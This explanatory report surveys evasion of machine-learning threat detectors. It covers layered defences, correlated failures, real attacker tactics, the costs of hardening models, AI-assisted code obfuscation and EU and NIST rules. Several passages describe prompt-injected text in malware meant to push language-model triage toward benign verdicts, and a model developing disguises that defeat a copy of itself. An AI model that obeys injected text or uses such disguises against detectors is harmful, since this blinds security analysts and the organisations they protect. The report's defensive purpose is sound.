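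The evidence has to come from a source the attacker can't write to. If a request for emergency access cites a maintenance ticket, software can check that the ticket exists, names the same engineer and covers the same system. An insider who can open a real ticket would still pass this check. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of harmless-sounding stories planted in malware, recommends testing whether models treat such stories as claims rather than facts. It also points out that an attacker benefits even if the verdict only drops from "malicious" to "suspicious", because analysts examine the malicious cases first.

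### Refusals and suspicious text

Koide and colleagues counted refusals and unreadable answers as successes for the attacker, because either can stop an automatic system from blocking a page. Their software repairs small formatting errors and treats serious ones as possible signs of manipulation. If such cases go to an analyst, an attacker can no longer hide an attack by making the model refuse, but can still use refusals to flood analysts with cases.

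A system can also treat injected text as a sign of malice. Sublime's product listed the fake browser data among its main reasons for flagging the phishing campaign. Canale found that 81 to 85% of the adaptive attacker's attempts led the models to classify the case as malicious, so an intruder who keeps trying may attract attention. Injected text is less useful as a warning sign when it is a short, plausible note like those real engineers write.

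Injected text also doesn't prove that the rest of an item is malicious, since somebody else may have added it. For example, a competitor could post a review containing instructions to AI systems on an online shop's website. If a phishing detector treats any such instructions as proof of malice, it may label the whole shop a phishing site.

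## The layers around the model and what real attackers do

Injected text can appear in harmless items, so it is better for a product to treat it as one piece of evidence among several. A model's verdict is usually treated the same way. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that a model is only one component of a deployed system, and that some inputs never reach it because a signature has already matched. An attacker therefore has to get past the other components as well.

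### What each layer can still catch

| Layer | What it checks | What it can still catch after the model is fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Patterns from known malware | A known program whose original code is still in the file |
| Reputation | How old and how common a file, sender or web address is, and who signed it | A file that almost nobody else has |
| Cloud checks | The file or its description, using larger models and newer data | Malware the vendor has learned about since the device's last update |
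| Behaviour monitoring | What the program does when it runs | Ransomware that starts encrypting files |
| Human review | Whatever the analyst looks up | Activity that makes no sense for that company |

Each layer has its own weakness. Signatures miss new malware, and reputation checks tend to penalise small developers, whose honest programs are also new and rare. Behaviour monitoring may react only after some damage, and human analysts are slow. A sandbox can take minutes to analyse a file, which was too long to protect Bad Rabbit's first victims.

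Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook combines four layers of defence against spam. The first looks for signs of automation, which also stops an attacker from sending many test queries in a short time. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting much faster than ordinary users. Only the fourth analyses the content itself, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack.

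A blocked spammer can't easily tell which layer was responsible. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may face a lower limit on how much it can post. Facebook may respond by banning the user, removing the post, asking for proof that the user is human, or waiting. This description covers the design but includes no measurement of how much spam gets through.

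Eykholt and Ahmed (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, criticise researchers for assuming that an attacker can bypass any defence outside the model. Under that assumption, the model itself has to be almost perfect. *Hacking AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also expects robustness to come mostly from the whole system, through redundant components and human oversight.

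### When layers fail together

Suppose a product has three layers, each of which misses 10% of malware, and an attack succeeds only if all three miss it. The combined result depends on whether they miss the same files:

| How the layers fail | Share missed | Missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% | 10 |
| Two always miss the same files | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 100 |
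| All three always miss the same files | 10% | 1,000 |

The second layer's overall miss rate generally matters less than its miss rate on the malicious files that the first layer missed. If the first layer misses 10% of malicious files, the second misses half of those, and the third independently misses 10% of the remainder, the three layers together miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5%.

Real antivirus products are far from independent. In Joyce and colleagues' study, every product initially missed the same 6,315 files. Even if each product missed half of all new malware, 70 independent products would all miss only about one new malicious file in 10²¹. Real products miss the same files partly because no vendor has a signature yet for a new program.

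Training detectors on the same data also causes them to share mistakes. The mislabelled files in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* misled eight detectors. Using the same features or copying other detectors' verdicts has a similar effect. Buying a second product may therefore add less protection than its test results suggest.

A shared component does too, such as the classifier in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that chooses which detectors examine a file.

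Layers that examine different kinds of evidence should share fewer mistakes. For example, padding a program's file with harmless text doesn't change which files the program encrypts when it runs. This variety may partly explain why three leading commercial engines caught most of PhantomCall's modified files.

Human review is less independent than it appears if the analyst relies on a model. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) studied people who used AI to work out what programs do. When the model confidently reported a security flaw that didn't exist, experts often followed it, and sometimes spent much longer on that part of the program than they would have without AI. The same could happen to an analyst who reads a triage model's false explanation before looking at the logs.

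Adding layers can reduce detection if a later layer can overrule an earlier one. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and a language model then closes the alerts for 31% of those, the lower figure from Canale's simulation. The company then investigates only 0.9 × 0.69, or 62%, of attacks. But if any layer can raise an alarm by itself, false alarms add up. Three independent layers that each flag 0.1% of harmless files together flag about 0.3%, or about 30 false alarms a day at a company that sees 10,000 harmless files daily.

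### Phishing pages from July 2022

Apruzzese and colleagues also asked whether real attackers use the mathematical methods that researchers study. A security company gave them records from a commercial detector that examines images of web pages. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 to human analysts because its results for them were uncertain. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 phishing pages that might have been made to fool the detector.

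The tricks were simple, and none requires a gradient or a surrogate model. On 25 pages the company's name appeared in an altered style, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 had cropped images, and 16 left the name out. Some pages used several tricks. Phishers have used many of these for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image.

The sample is seriously limited, though, because it contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence would never have reached the analysts, and an attacker with a good gradient method would aim for exactly that result. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, so they could have overlooked changes too small to see. They acknowledge that they can't be certain how the pages were made. In slides from February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the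 question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

A competition in 2021 offers better evidence that attackers don't need gradients. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven hidden detectors accepted them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winning team of two used only 320 queries because they knew in detail how web pages work, but they took 42 days. One person reached the same result in 12 days with 608 queries, and another team, probably using automation, made 9,982. An attack that uses few queries can therefore still take a lot of human work. Unlike most phishers, the contestants could see the detectors' scores.

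### Surveys and incident records

One reading of this evidence is that attackers rarely need sophisticated methods. The head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos argued this in 2022, in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He saw little reason to prioritise adversarial examples because many common attacks already get past detection. He added that the optimisation takes a criminal few resources compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common trace.

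Many intruders avoid the file detector entirely. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) cites the security company Picus Labs, which found that eight of the ten leading attack techniques serve to avoid detection or keep access. These include misusing ordinary administration tools and stealing saved passwords, which let an intruder log in without having to disguise a malicious file. Some state-aligned groups bypass a computer's security software by attaching remote-control hardware to the machine.

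Attackers are even more constrained against network detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't see a detector's gradients or query it freely, and that its features are too interdependent to change at will. It considers blind changes, made without knowledge of the model, more practical.

The other interpretation is that defenders rarely look for these attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews with machine-learning practitioners in which almost two thirds rated security as important or very important, yet 24% hadn't heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, also cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, most participants didn't know how to respond to such attacks. People who have never heard of evasion are unlikely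 to report it. A successful evasion also triggers no alert, and an investigator who later finds the malware may record it simply as a file the antivirus missed.

Public incident records have this problem. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

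MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of evidence for the techniques in its ATLAS catalogue: "feasible" if researchers have shown that a technique works, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. ATLAS also separates exercises from incidents in its case studies. PromptRiskDB's copies of two of these records, *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* and *Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks*, class the attacks on Cylance and on Kaspersky's network as exercises, so two of the best-known attacks on malware detectors are not evidence of criminal use.

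The MITRE ATLAS catalogue grew from 33 case studies in September 2025 to 57 in 2026, according to the training organisation EC-Council. But *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a recent expansion that focused on AI agents and language models, so the increase is little evidence that evasion of malware detectors has become more common. Some of the expensive cases also involve systems other than threat detectors. A MITRE fact sheet cites losses of more than $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition.

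The first reading is more convincing about gradients, because attackers have easier methods that work. Some attackers do still target the models. Spammers have cast false votes to mislead mail filters, somebody sent crafted files to antivirus companies in 2013, and Talos has counted 84 malware samples containing text aimed at language models. These attackers seem to have relied on guesswork and copying. The second reading is more convincing about how often such methods succeed, because nobody has a reliable count of the attacks that went unnoticed.

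Whether an attacker uses gradients or guesses also matters less than the debate suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that an attacker could run much the same search without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. A vendor therefore can't dismiss an attack just because the researchers who found it used gradients.

### When a hardened model is worth its cost

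Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should protect the system around a model before they harden the model itself. They compare the expected cost of errors. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the hardened model handles attacks as well as other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then make equally many errors when:

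(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z, which simplifies to z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. This calculation excludes the computation needed for training, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount.

If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss of accuracy in the same example rises to about 8.7 points. Ransomware that shuts down a hospital could easily do that much harm. But overall accuracy is a poor measure for a threat detector. If nearly all files are harmless and the lost 0.95 points consist of false alarms, the false positive rate rises by almost a percentage point, when many detection tasks need it below 0.1%. Running a hardened model alongside an ordinary one, as Microsoft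 does with its monotone models, avoids some of this trade-off.

### Whether AI makes evasion or analysis cheaper

AI can help attackers disguise programs and help defenders understand them. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) tested both sides in April 2026. The researchers took a small program that checks a password and disguised its code with an academic tool. They then asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to recover the password without running the program. Two of the 22 versions caused technical failures, which left 20 results:

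| Disguise | Solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 | $0.43 |
| One method | 4 of 6 | $0.47 to about $6 |
| Two methods | 3 of 6 | $1.08 to about $5 |
| Heaviest combinations | 0 of 7 | about $2 to $6 |

The researchers strengthened six of the disguises that the model had already solved. The model solved all six again, but one took more than four times as long and cost 4.5 times as much.

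The researchers then had the same model write new disguises, test them on a fresh copy of itself and improve them. The final versions of all three designs defeated the model. It reached the $10 spending limit after 56 minutes on one and failed on another after 46 minutes, at a cost of $8.83. It failed on the third even with a hint that the program hid something. Without the hint, it accepted the program's innocent-looking purpose and stopped. Elastic estimates that a motivated attacker could develop such a disguise in a long weekend.

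This is a marked change from a year earlier, when *Simplicity by Obfuscation* (2025) found that models asked to disguise code tended to make it simpler. But the two studies used different methods, and Elastic's repeated testing may explain much of the difference.

At $5 per file, a company that sent 10,000 files a day to such a model would pay $50,000 a day, even if every analysis failed. Attackers pay for a disguise once and can reuse it. But the experiment leaves out much of what a real product does. The model could not run the program, and Elastic expects the attackers' advantage to shrink as models gain tools to run programs. A sandbox can reveal that a program encrypts files even if no one understands its code. A detector can also treat a heavy disguise as suspicious, although legitimate companies disguise software too, to protect it from copying.

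Elastic also hid instructions to the model in some of the programs, but none of the instructions worked. A researcher there expected a skilled person to see through one of the successful disguises in five minutes, but didn't test this. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested three AI agents on 24 tasks from hacking competitions in 2026 and found weaknesses that fit Elastic's results. The agents trusted what they observed too readily, ran short of context and persisted with failing plans. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI-Assisted Reverse Engineering* adds that a program containing everything needed to reveal its secrets can't hide them forever, so a disguise only increases the effort needed to find them.

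Intruders may save more by automating ordinary work. Anthropic says a cyber espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025 stood out for using an AI agent to coordinate the stages of an attack. The campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. Cheap automation would let more people carry out the attacks that already get past detectors, even if evasion techniques didn't improve.

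### Legal duties and official advice

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The Act originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, which would last until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III.

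Most threat detectors probably fall outside Article 15 whatever the date. Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Some doubt remains because recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding. A product that scores employees' behaviour to find insider threats might fall under Annex III's separate entry on monitoring workers.

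The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers security software more directly. It lists antivirus programs and intrusion detection systems among the "important" products that face stricter assessment. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. It is less clear whether a way to fool a model counts as a vulnerability, but there is some precedent. CERT/CC issued a vulnerability notice for Cylance, and the US vulnerability database lists the Proofpoint flaw.

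NIST's guidance is voluntary. Besides its taxonomy of attacks, NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile in December 2025, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI and covers the use of AI for defence. Tekeste and colleagues caution that standards and regulations don't directly provide technical assurance of robustness. They can require a company to check its detector, but the result depends on how good the check is.

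National agencies give similar advice. In 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US agency CISA and partners in other countries published guidelines advising developers to model the threats to an AI system and monitor its inputs and behaviour. In December 2025, the British agency warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and advised designers to limit the damage a manipulated model can do.

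The most specific advice for threat detectors is still in the 2019 notice on Cylance from CERT/CC, which CISA sponsors. The notice recommends that companies add checks at the mail server, web proxy or network, so that the antivirus program isn't the only check on a downloaded file. It also recommends that vendors test their models with public attack tools. Researchers developed many of those tools for images, so vendors also need tests that modify real programs and confirm that the modified programs still run.
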